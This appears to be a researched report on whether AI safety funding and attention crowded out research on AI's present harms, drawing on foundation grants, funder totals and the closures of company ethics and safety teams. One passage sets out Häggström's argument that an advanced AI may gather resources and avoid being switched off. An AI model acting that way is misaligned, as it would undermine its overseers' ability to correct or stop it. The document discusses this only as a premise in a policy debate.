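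Air pollution is a harder case because climate change could plausibly have taken attention from it. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and comes from many of the same emissions as climate change, and cleaner air benefits the people who pay for it almost at once. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, doesn't think climate change took attention from it. He says rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen worldwide over three decades, though not in the poorer countries. It might have fallen faster without the climate movement, so the comparison shows that an older concern can survive alongside a larger one, but doesn't show that the older concern loses nothing.

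*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, May 2023) challenged the new prominence of extinction risk. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic, has since said publicly that he was wrong to think this concern would distract from other AI harms, both in individual people's opinions and among the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they have mostly been unwilling to work together. When he criticized coverage of the Coxon resignation in autumn 2026, he complained that cyberattacks were being neglected, not bias.

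### Other causes of the losses

Harms-focused researchers may also have lost jobs and funding for reasons that have little to do with concern about extinction risk. On this account, technology companies laid off ethics staff, politicians who opposed research on discrimination cancelled grants, and nonprofits of many kinds lost income. Some decline was to be expected anyway, since the 2017 ethics fund had nearly run out of money before ChatGPT was released.

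Campos and Schiff describe how a huge rise in investment after ChatGPT moved power from universities and nonprofits to the few companies that could afford the data, computing and salaries. University groups had to compete with those companies for staff whether they studied fairness or loss of control.

Political hostility also affected both fields. Some safety advocates even think that the association with AI ethics hurt their own field. They say that Trump officials and many people in Congress came to associate "safety" with AI ethics and stopped listening to anyone who used the word. This claim rests on the advocates' impressions of Washington.

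Even if companies and governments made the cuts, safety funding could have made their effects worse. Suppose a company closes an ethics team and its members look for posts at nonprofits. If philanthropic money for AI is growing quickly but almost all of it goes to catastrophic-risk work, the company caused the loss, and the donors' choices help explain why it lasted. This is a milder charge than critics usually make. It also applies only to donors who might have paid for those posts, so the argument still depends on where the safety money came from.

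### If the catastrophic risks are real

The argument from priority says that if AI might kill everyone, some money and attention should move to preventing that, even at other work's expense. Häggström thinks that whether the risk is real may matter more than whether crowding out happened. He quotes Meredith Whittaker's description of it as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" and agrees that, if she is right, there is a strong case for putting the resources elsewhere. His own case has three premises:

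1. People can build a machine vastly better than humans at the thinking needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and it would be strange if it had happened to find the best design possible.
2. They can do so fairly soon. Häggström treats this as very uncertain, but notes that many estimates fell from decades in 2020 to less than ten years by 2024.
3. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may put other goals above human welfare. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

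Häggström concedes that the third premise is not proven, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore it. Richards and colleagues answer that forecasts involve more unknowns the further ahead they look, so plans based on distant forecasts are impractical. Lazar and colleagues think the history of technology suggests that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

People can also take long-term risk seriously without wanting to shift attention towards it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, say they are concerned about short-, mid- and long-term risks, but they want the debate to concentrate on accountability instead of artificial general intelligence.

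People who argue that AI safety deserved priority either concede that funding shifted away from harms-focused research or leave that question open. Even if the risk is large, it does not follow that harms-focused research should lose funding. *Closing the Gap* estimates that outside funding for AI safety in 2024 was about half of one percent of what investors had put into generative AI the year before, so safety advocates could have sought money from much larger budgets.

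Some people conclude that the dispute over whether AI's extinction risk distracts from its present harms is about how large each risk is. If everyone agreed that AI had more than a one in ten chance of killing all humans within a few decades, few would object to the attention that risk receives, whereas a risk that everyone agreed was minuscule would deserve almost none of a minister's time. The comparison also requires estimates of present harms, which writers often illustrate with one or two striking cases but seldom measure.

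This probably explains why the quarrel is so bitter, but agreement on the odds would not settle whether safety funding crowded out ethics research. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could still disagree about whether an ethics institute would have received a larger grant if there had been no safety donors.

### Joint work instead of a choice

Other writers reject the choice between the fields, and some did so long before ChatGPT. Seth Baum (2016) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people worried about short-term problems and people worried about long-term ones both face a hard struggle in a profession that builds AI for its own sake. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

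Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way to cooperate without settling the disagreement. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people who cannot agree on principles agree on a particular measure, each for their own reasons. This suits cases where the dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

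One person may fear companies that profit from surveillance, and another may fear that a future generation will use AI to make its values permanent. Both could support limits on tools that covertly steer what people see and do. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

Their reasons are political. Almost two years before ChatGPT, they warned that rival groups who treat officials' attention as zero-sum could undercut each other, because officials may start to see them as interest groups instead of experts. Their cautionary example is the 2003 public quarrel between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which left people with a caricature of the field. Their more hopeful example is the scientists who agreed to oppose missile defences and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic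 Missile Treaty. The parallel is loose, since those scientists did not have to argue about whether nuclear weapons were dangerous, while the two AI camps disagree about whether one of the dangers exists.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements may break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. An agreement may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and commits nobody to anything.

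Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, draw on corporate risk management, which rates each risk by its likelihood and impact. On their tentative chart, human extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a lower impact. They compare this to a chemicals company that must prevent spills now and also prepare for when its carbon-heavy business is no longer viable. Competent executives would plan for both, in proportion to the risk. Recognising a risk doesn't oblige a company to spend money on it. The company can tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it or stop the activity that causes it.

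Sætra and Danaher say that if attention is scarce enough, it might even be right to suppress some approaches, but they want both sides to argue this openly. Their chart requires an estimate of how likely extinction is, and the two sides cannot agree on one. Some critics also regard the choice of which risks to measure as political. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies", and Gebru and Torres link their ideas to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics with these views would agree to fill in a chart, and they see perhaps a slim chance of a truce on matters such as audits and military AI.

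The record so far supports their doubts. Campos and Schiff find that safety organisations built close ties with AI companies and largely failed to form coalitions with AI ethics, a more natural ally. In 2022 Gebru hoped to launch a "Slow AI" movement, but the next year she condemned the letter calling for a pause. Häggström wants the two fields to unite against accelerationists, who think excessive caution is the real danger. But in a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark.

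*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analyses 3,555 papers and finds several research problems common to both fields. It describes four ways the fields can deal with each other (radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging) and recommends critical bridging. Roytburg and Miller also call for shared research programmes and venues. Shared problems make cooperation easier, but they do not bring in money by themselves, and the partners in a joint programme could still compete for its budget.

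### The facts in dispute

Agreement about values would still leave five factual questions on which the two sides part:

- Whose money was it, and would any of it otherwise have gone to harms-focused research?
- What caused the losses: the growth of safety work, or decisions that companies and governments would have made anyway?
- Who gained access to policymakers, and did they take places from harms-focused groups, take them from companies or fill new ones?
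- Does attention trade off on front pages and in committee hearings, even if it does not in public opinion?
- Did researchers leave work on fairness for AI safety, or did the new safety researchers come from subjects unrelated to either field?

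## Philanthropic money: who gave what, and whether any donor switched

Most of the foundations known for funding harms-focused research before ChatGPT were still funding it in 2025 or 2026, and none appears to have moved that money to catastrophic-risk work. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that donors dropped harms-focused research for safety, but it doesn't show what newer donors would otherwise have funded. Safety funding has grown so fast since 2024 that harms-focused research's share of the two fields' combined funding has almost certainly fallen.

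No single set of accounts covers both fields. Safety funders and their supporters publish running totals, partly to help people looking for grants. Research on bias or surveillance seems to have no equivalent, so figures for its funding have to come from foundations' announcements and the donor lists of individual institutes.

### Safety funding before 2025

Early spending on AI safety was small. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the main organisations in the effective altruism (EA) movement, put worldwide spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that EA donors spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

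For 2022 there are grant records from the main EA funds, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $73m |
| FTX Future Fund, February to August | $32m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7m |
| Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals | $5m |

That comes to about $117 million. The total may include a little money twice, because Coefficient Giving supplied about two-fifths of the Long-Term Future Fund's income that year. FTX accounted for more than a quarter of the total, though it may never have paid some of its grants in full. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for all of 2022, but this replaced only a small part of what FTX had been giving.

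*Closing the Gap* estimates AI safety philanthropy at $110–130 million in 2024, close to the 2022 total. The two counts use different methods, so the match may be partly coincidence, but they suggest that this funding hardly grew in the two years after ChatGPT, when critics were complaining most. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts both resources and legislators' attention. If she meant grants, there was not yet much new safety money to cause such a shift.

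Definitions make a large difference to these totals. Coefficient Giving's safety grants for 2024 have at least three published values:

- $46 million for technical safety research alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026);
- $50–63 million in *Closing the Gap*;
- $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations), according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

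The largest of these figures is more than *Closing the Gap* reports for the whole field. Compared with the $73 million for 2022, the $168 million figure for 2024 implies that Coefficient's safety giving more than doubled, while the $50–63 million figure implies that it fell.

Totals for grantmaking funds also exclude gifts made directly to an organisation. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $4 million. Together they gave more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the whole field in 2022. The fund totals do not include the Future of Life Institute's income either.

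The *Overview* cannot be used to compare the two fields. It was designed to measure spending on the dangers of much more advanced AI, so it leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market.

### The surge of 2025 and 2026

The large increase came later. Coefficient Giving reports these commitments:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
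| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m so far |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, as much as in all of 2025. This seems to have surprised Coefficient, whose chief executive had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could use more money later.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for the speed. Its staff increasingly expect AI to transform the world within a few years. They also expect a wave of new philanthropic money, and want organisations to be large enough to use it well when it arrives.

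Other safety funders are growing too. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, gives these figures for the largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m |
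| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

The total rises from about $535 million to $1.75 billion, but many of the entries are guesses. For Longview, the *bulletin* takes the growth in a total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026 and doubles it to get $350 million. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is about $50 million higher than Coefficient's own. Some funders also give to each other, so the table counts some money twice. Even if the 2026 total is a third too high, safety funding will have more than doubled in a year.

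These are also commitments, which recipients spend over several years. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years, and its grant of at least $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two. A billion dollars committed in 2026 therefore won't all be spent that year.

### Grants to harms-focused groups

The best evidence on harms-focused funding just after ChatGPT's release comes from the Ford and MacArthur foundations' grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People.

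| Recipient | Ford | MacArthur |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.21m (2019); $0.20m (2020); $0.57m over five years (2021); $1.33m over three years (August 2023) | $0.50m over two years (2023) |
| AI for the People | $0.30m (2021) | $0.20m over two years (2021); $0.35m over two years (2023) |
| DAIR | $1.00m over three years (2021); $1.10m over two years (August 2023) | $1.00m over two years (2021) |

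The two foundations awarded these groups $3.28 million in 2023, almost as much as the $3.48 million they had awarded in the previous four years combined. It is fairer to spread each multi-year grant evenly over its term, which gives the three groups about $1.0 million from the two foundations to spend in 2022 and $1.9 million in 2024. The 2022 and 2024 figures exclude Ford's grant to AI for the People because its length is unclear.

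Most of the increase went to the Algorithmic Justice League, whose yearly amount rose from about $0.1 million to $0.8 million. DAIR's yearly amount stayed between $0.8 million and $0.9 million because a larger Ford grant roughly made up for the end of MacArthur's.

These grants rule out a sudden withdrawal by two of the field's main donors, but they are weaker evidence against a gradual one. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been considering its August 2023 awards before the extinction statement that May. The recipients also have famous founders or strong ties to the two foundations. A small, little-known institute could have lost its funding in the same year without affecting these figures.

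On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they intended to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. The pledge shows what they wanted to support, but they set no timetable, so it can't be put into a yearly series. The programme would be large if the money were spent over two years but modest if it were spread over ten.

The pledge came five months after the extinction statement, but the release of ChatGPT could equally have prompted it, so the pledge is not clear evidence of crowding in.

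### What Humanity AI's $500 million pays for

The largest commitment to harms-focused work came in October 2025. Ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative co-chaired by the Omidyar Network and MacArthur, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The other eight foundations are Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and Siegel.

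Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, but harms-focused research will receive much less. The MacArthur Foundation lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each funder has promised grants in at least one of them, so a foundation could keep its promise by funding only work to help schools adapt to AI or protect artists' copyright. Some of these grants would address present harms, and others would go to ordinary education or arts projects about AI.

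Humanity AI's partners will probably give most of the money directly, through what they call "aligned" grants from their own budgets. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages money for donors, runs a smaller pooled fund.

This arrangement makes it hard to say how much of the money is new. The ten foundations promise "new investments", but don't say in their announcements how much they were already spending on the same subjects. Ford could presumably count a renewed grant to an AI accountability group towards the $500 million, even if it would have renewed the grant anyway. Part of the 2023 pledge could also fall within the same five years, so adding the two pledges together might count some grants twice.

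Humanity AI, the pooled fund, announced its first awards on 12 May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Of the $18 million, $8 million went to named projects and $10 million was for a later open call. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* mentions 12 grantees but lists ten, each with $500,000. The other $3 million for named projects is for AI Civics, which Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. Humanity AI may have reached 12 by counting those two organizations.

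About half of the ten clearly do harms-focused work:

- the AI Now Institute;
- DAIR;
- the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group;
- the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice;
- TechEquity, which campaigns on the technology industry's economic effects.

The other grants went to the Pulitzer Center for journalism, Student Defense for guidance to colleges, Kinfolk Tech for art and public memory, the Council on Foreign Relations, and Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together. AI Civics will begin with public meetings in libraries. These may build support for rules on AI, but they are not research.

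Even these awards may partly replace older grants. Ford's two-year grant to DAIR from August 2023 would have ended around August 2025. DAIR then received $500,000 from a pool that includes Ford. Without knowing what else Ford gave DAIR in 2025 and 2026, we can't tell whether DAIR gained funding overall. Seven of the ten Humanity AI partners are also listed among Data & Society's supporters for 2025, so the AI Civics money comes largely from donors that already supported Data & Society.

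Humanity AI opened the $10 million call on 10 September 2026, and applications close on 21 October, so it has made no awards yet. The call covers only three of Humanity AI's five priorities: education, labour and the economy, and the humanities. Humanity AI (2026) says it especially wants applicants who have not seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI.

Harms-focused institutes could still apply, but the terms don't suit many of them. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years and excludes projects that are mainly research. An audit of a workplace monitoring system could qualify if the monitored workers lead it, but a university study of the same system probably could not. This money may do a lot to address AI's present harms without funding much research on them.

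### Loss of share

The total funding for harms-focused research in 2022 is unknown, but the growth of safety funding is enough to judge whether harms-focused research lost share. To keep its share, its funding would have had to grow at the same rate. Coefficient's safety commitments are set to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If harms-focused research received $50 million in 2024 (an invented figure), it would need $300 million in 2026 to keep pace with Coefficient alone. Humanity AI's $100 million a year would cover less than half of that $250 million increase, even if all of it were new money and went to harms-focused research.

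The gap is also wide between individual organisations. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research averages at least $35 million a year. Its grant to Epoch AI averages almost $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million under Coefficient's previous four years of support. The safety laboratory FAR.AI secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient's largest safety grant, to a new alignment research group, Resolution, is worth up to $160 million, which is 20 times the total of Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants.

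These figures are grants, not total incomes, and most of the organisations have other donors. Technical safety groups also need expensive computing, while an institute that interviews warehouse workers does not. The gap therefore doesn't prove that one field is well funded and the other poorly funded. But harms-focused researchers who feel they have become a small part of a field they helped to establish are right as far as funding goes.

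### Which donors changed direction

Harms-focused research can lose share of funding without being crowded out. A more direct test is whether foundations that had funded it cut that funding as they began funding work on catastrophic risk.

Of the seven funders that joined Data & Society's list in 2014, five were still supporting it in 2025, according to its *Annual Report*: Ford, MacArthur, Knight, the Open Society Foundations and the National Science Foundation. The other two, the Gates and Sloan foundations, were no longer listed, though either may have left long before ChatGPT.

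The evidence for the main donors is uneven:

| Donor | Harms-focused support since ChatGPT | Sign of a switch to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Larger grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR in 2023; Data & Society in 2025; Humanity AI | None |
| MacArthur | Grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and AI for the People in 2023; Data & Society in 2025; Humanity AI | None, though it has a new programme on AI and the economy |
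| Omidyar Network | Data & Society in 2025; co-chair of Humanity AI | None |
| Mozilla | Data & Society in 2025; Humanity AI | None |
| Luminate, Open Society and Hewlett | Data & Society in 2025 | None, but the evidence is thin |
| Schmidt Sciences | None found | Funds safety research, but with no sign of earlier harms-focused grants that it cut |

There is good evidence that Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Mozilla did not switch to catastrophic-risk work. All four helped found Humanity AI three years after ChatGPT's release, when catastrophic-risk work was already prominent and they could have funded that instead. Their stated reasons are close to the critics'. Lori McGlinchey, who runs Ford's technology programme, wants to build fundamental rights into how people design and govern technology. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, thinks the stakes are too high to leave decisions to a few companies.

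MacArthur's new programme, AI Opportunity, could still affect the institutes that MacArthur has funded. It focuses on the economy and the workforce, and aims to widen who creates, uses and benefits from AI. If its budget comes out of grants for research on surveillance or discrimination, some harms-focused groups will lose money. But that money would go to work on another of AI's present effects, and safety funders would have played no part in the change.

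The evidence is much weaker for Luminate, Open Society and Hewlett. Data & Society's list gives names without amounts, so a foundation that had cut its grant by 90% would still be on it. The list also can't show whether any of the three has started funding catastrophic-risk work elsewhere. At most, it shows that none of them had stopped funding Data & Society by 2025.

Schmidt Sciences is the closest to a counterexample. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy, created it in 2024 to combine much of their science funding. In 2025 it made 27 grants from a $10 million AI safety science programme, and that amount is expected to roughly double in 2026, according to the *bulletin*. It was also among FAR.AI's main supporters. But most of its AI work concerns beneficial uses and faster progress, and it is not among Data & Society's supporters for 2025, so its safety grants look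 like an addition to a science budget.

Two earlier donors have since taken up other projects. Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to the 2017 AI ethics fund. His more recent project is a $10 million competition to restore trust in American institutions, according to the news site Observer, which surveyed technology philanthropists in July 2026. Most of the prize money went to a California newsroom that uses AI to track legislators' votes and donations. The Gates Foundation, which once supported Data & Society, has joined Anthropic in committing $200 million to programmes that use Claude to screen possible vaccines and help health workers and farmers.

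If either donor reduced its support for harms-focused research, the money seems to have gone to journalism or global health, not to catastrophic risk.

### Where new money would otherwise have gone

Donors who started giving after ChatGPT's release, or gave far more after it, are harder to judge because they had no earlier grants for harms-focused research that they could have cut.

Coefficient Giving's practice supports the view that EA donors would otherwise have funded their other causes. Its staff compare the value of an extra dollar across causes, and its chief executive says they still face some zero-sum decisions between them. If the growth of its AI budget limited other funding, it was probably funding for another of its own causes. Even those causes may not have lost money in absolute terms, because Coefficient is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare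 in 2026.

There is also little sign that other wealthy technology donors were ready to give large sums to AI ethics. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan put AI money into disease research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, have given universities and non-profits computing time worth $108 million. Sam Altman contributed $14 million to a $60 million experiment with basic income. Most of the donors in the Observer's survey chose neither AI safety nor AI ethics, though Hoffman's gift is an exception and the survey covers only a handful of famous people.

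Longview's advice to donors could draw money away from harms-focused research, and no public grant record would show it. Longview designs giving plans for rich people and directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. Some of its clients probably came because they already feared a catastrophe. Others may have had a vaguer worry about AI and been willing to hear about discrimination or surveillance.

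The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a new donor with a real choice. It plans to give away about $1 billion in 2026, divided among life sciences, the economic effects of AI, support for communities, and what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people. All of this comes from one budget, so more for safety could well mean less for something else. The foundation has also set aside $50 million to help community non-profits engage with AI (OpenAI Foundation, *Committing to communities*, 2026), which counts as neither AI safety funding nor funding for tech-ethics and harms-focused research.

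Some harms-focused groups might have turned down the OpenAI Foundation's money. Data & Society refuses gifts that would compromise its independence, and it would at least have to consider whether a grant from a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI would do so. If a group would have refused the money, it did not lose that money to safety organisations.

New safety money could also hurt harms-focused groups by raising salaries. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher pay to compete for talented people. An institute that hires from the same pool must then match that pay or lose candidates, and each of its own grants buys less work. This would mostly affect the hiring of technical staff, such as model auditors, because an anthropologist who studies gig workers is less likely to have an offer from a safety laboratory.

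Harms-focused research is a small field, so even a small diversion by new donors would matter. If 2% of the $1.75 billion expected for safety in 2026 would otherwise have gone to the field, the loss would be $35 million, more than four times Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants. The public records are good enough to rule out a mass switch by the old donors, but not to detect a loss of that size among the new ones.

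## Government programmes and company teams: other causes of the losses

Technology companies closed ethics teams to save money and release products faster, and OpenAI later broke up safety teams under similar pressure. There is no sign that any company gave an ethics team's jobs to people working on catastrophic risk. The role of governments is harder to judge. In the United States, political hostility to research on diversity and misinformation explains most of the losses. The critics' claim that AI safety crowded out ethics research is stronger in Britain, where ministers dropped bias from the work of an institute they had set up at the height of the alarm about advanced AI.

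### The ethics teams

The first four teams in this table did harms-focused work. The three OpenAI teams worked wholly or partly on the risks of much more advanced AI.

| Team | Closed | Size | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | about 24 | Separate teams for specific issues would work better |
| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | November 2022 | 17, of whom one stayed | None for this team; Elon Musk was cutting staff across the company |
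| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | about 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | The work would move into product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | unknown | Staff would be closer to product development |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | about 25 | The work would move into research teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | early 2026 | 7 | Staff moved to other teams |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 (OpenAI denies closing it) | unknown | Safety would be more closely tied to research |

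Two of the ethics teams closed before ChatGPT came out. Meta set up Responsible Innovation in 2018 to look for possible harms to society in its products. Shortly before the team closed, Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Mark Zuckerberg had warned that teams would shrink. Meta planned to reassign most of the two dozen staff but did not guarantee all of them a job. The official reason was that several teams with narrower tasks would do better than a central one (GamesIndustry.biz, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*). Cost is the likelier motive, and nothing connects the decision to safety grants.

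Musk fired most of Twitter's AI ethics team within about a week of taking over the company. According to Business Insider India, its members had rushed to publish their studies of disinformation and AI ethics before he arrived, because they expected to lose their jobs. AdExchanger's *Big Tech's Cost-Cutting Slashes AI Ethics, Trust And Safety* (2023) reports that one of the team's 17 members stayed. Futurism points out that the team had been working to make Twitter's algorithm more transparent, which Musk had called for.

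Only Musk, in these cases, had both funded catastrophic-risk work and closed an ethics team. But he was laying off more than half of Twitter's workforce at the time, and by the following March he was reportedly hiring people to build a rival to ChatGPT. Politics may also have mattered. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, told WIRED that people misread ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" rather than as science (reproduced in Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

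Microsoft is the clearest case of commercial pressure, because an executive was recorded explaining the decision. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganisation in October 2022 left the Ethics and Society team with about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but he said the team would survive. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that the team was being eliminated.

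The team's last projects show why it was inconvenient to Microsoft. It warned that the company's new image generator could copy living artists' styles from a simple prompt, and suggested blocking the artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft says it made changes in response to the memo. Microsoft was also telling investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

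Microsoft's team lost most of its members in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and seven months before the extinction statement. Some reports miss this and give the team's peak size as the number laid off in 2023. AdExchanger, for instance, reported that Microsoft laid off all 30 members, but most had already moved to other jobs in the company.

Safety donors could be blamed indirectly for what happened at Microsoft. The models the company was hurrying to release came from OpenAI, so if Coefficient Giving's old $30 million grant to OpenAI did speed up the race, it also added to the pressure on Microsoft's ethicists. The grant was less than 0.3% of the $11 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by then, though it came when OpenAI was much smaller. But this would be an effect of one old grant to an AI developer, whereas the crowding-out complaint concerns the growth of safety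 work after 2022.

Other companies made smaller cuts. Amazon's streaming service Twitch closed a new AI ethics team and laid off about 15% of the staff who monitored abuse, according to former employees quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). The Financial Times reported that Google had also cut responsible-AI jobs. Google told Bove that the report was inaccurate and that the company was still investing in its responsible-AI teams (*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, 2023).

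Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, which draws on the same Financial Times report, says that dozens of ethics staff were affected, among tens of thousands of layoffs. That could still be a large share of such a small specialism. But the companies also cut other staff who dealt with present harms, including 200 content moderators at Meta and a third of a Google department that worked on misinformation and radicalisation. This looks like a general cutback in costly work that brought in no revenue.

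Of the four teams, only Meta's Responsible AI team closed after the extinction statement, so the timing allows for displacement. But where its staff went does not fit that explanation. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that most joined the team building generative AI products and others moved to AI infrastructure, and it places the reorganisation within Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency". According to Computing, Meta said it wanted the staff closer to "core product development". Meta was also unlikely to favour catastrophic-risk work, since its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was one of the best-known people dismissing the danger.

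TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* adds a guess from Michael Bennett of Northeastern University that Meta might expect new laws soon and prefer preparing for compliance to paying for internal advice on ethics. If so, success in getting governments to regulate AI may have made the company's own ethicists look less necessary. But Bennett was referring to President Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act, which both cover discrimination as well as dangerous models, and harms-focused researchers had themselves campaigned for such rules.

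Microsoft again comes closest to having swapped ethics work for safety work. Four months after closing its Ethics and Society team, it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a group to set safety standards for advanced AI. This could support the suspicion that concern about future dangers replaced attention to present ones. However, joining an industry group does not replace a team that reviews products, and Microsoft said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI.

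### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's best-known safety team had trouble getting the computing power it had been promised, which would be surprising if companies had been moving resources from ethics to safety.

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to this. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of the six said that nobody had defined the promise, which might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year.

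Office politics made the shortage of computing power worse. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after that, though another said it had been a problem from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both leaders left, and reassigned the other 25 or so people. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

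OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned that October. In early 2026 it broke up a seven-person team that promoted its stated mission of ensuring that general AI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team doesn't fit neatly into either field, so its closure is weak evidence about the balance between them.

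In the most recent case, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this but, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), did not dispute that different people are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. Calcalist reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the change as a "deeper integration" of research, safety and model development.

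OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to drop what he called side quests. TNW adds that the head of safety and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, both left during the wider reshuffle, so safety was not thriving at the expense of ethics there.

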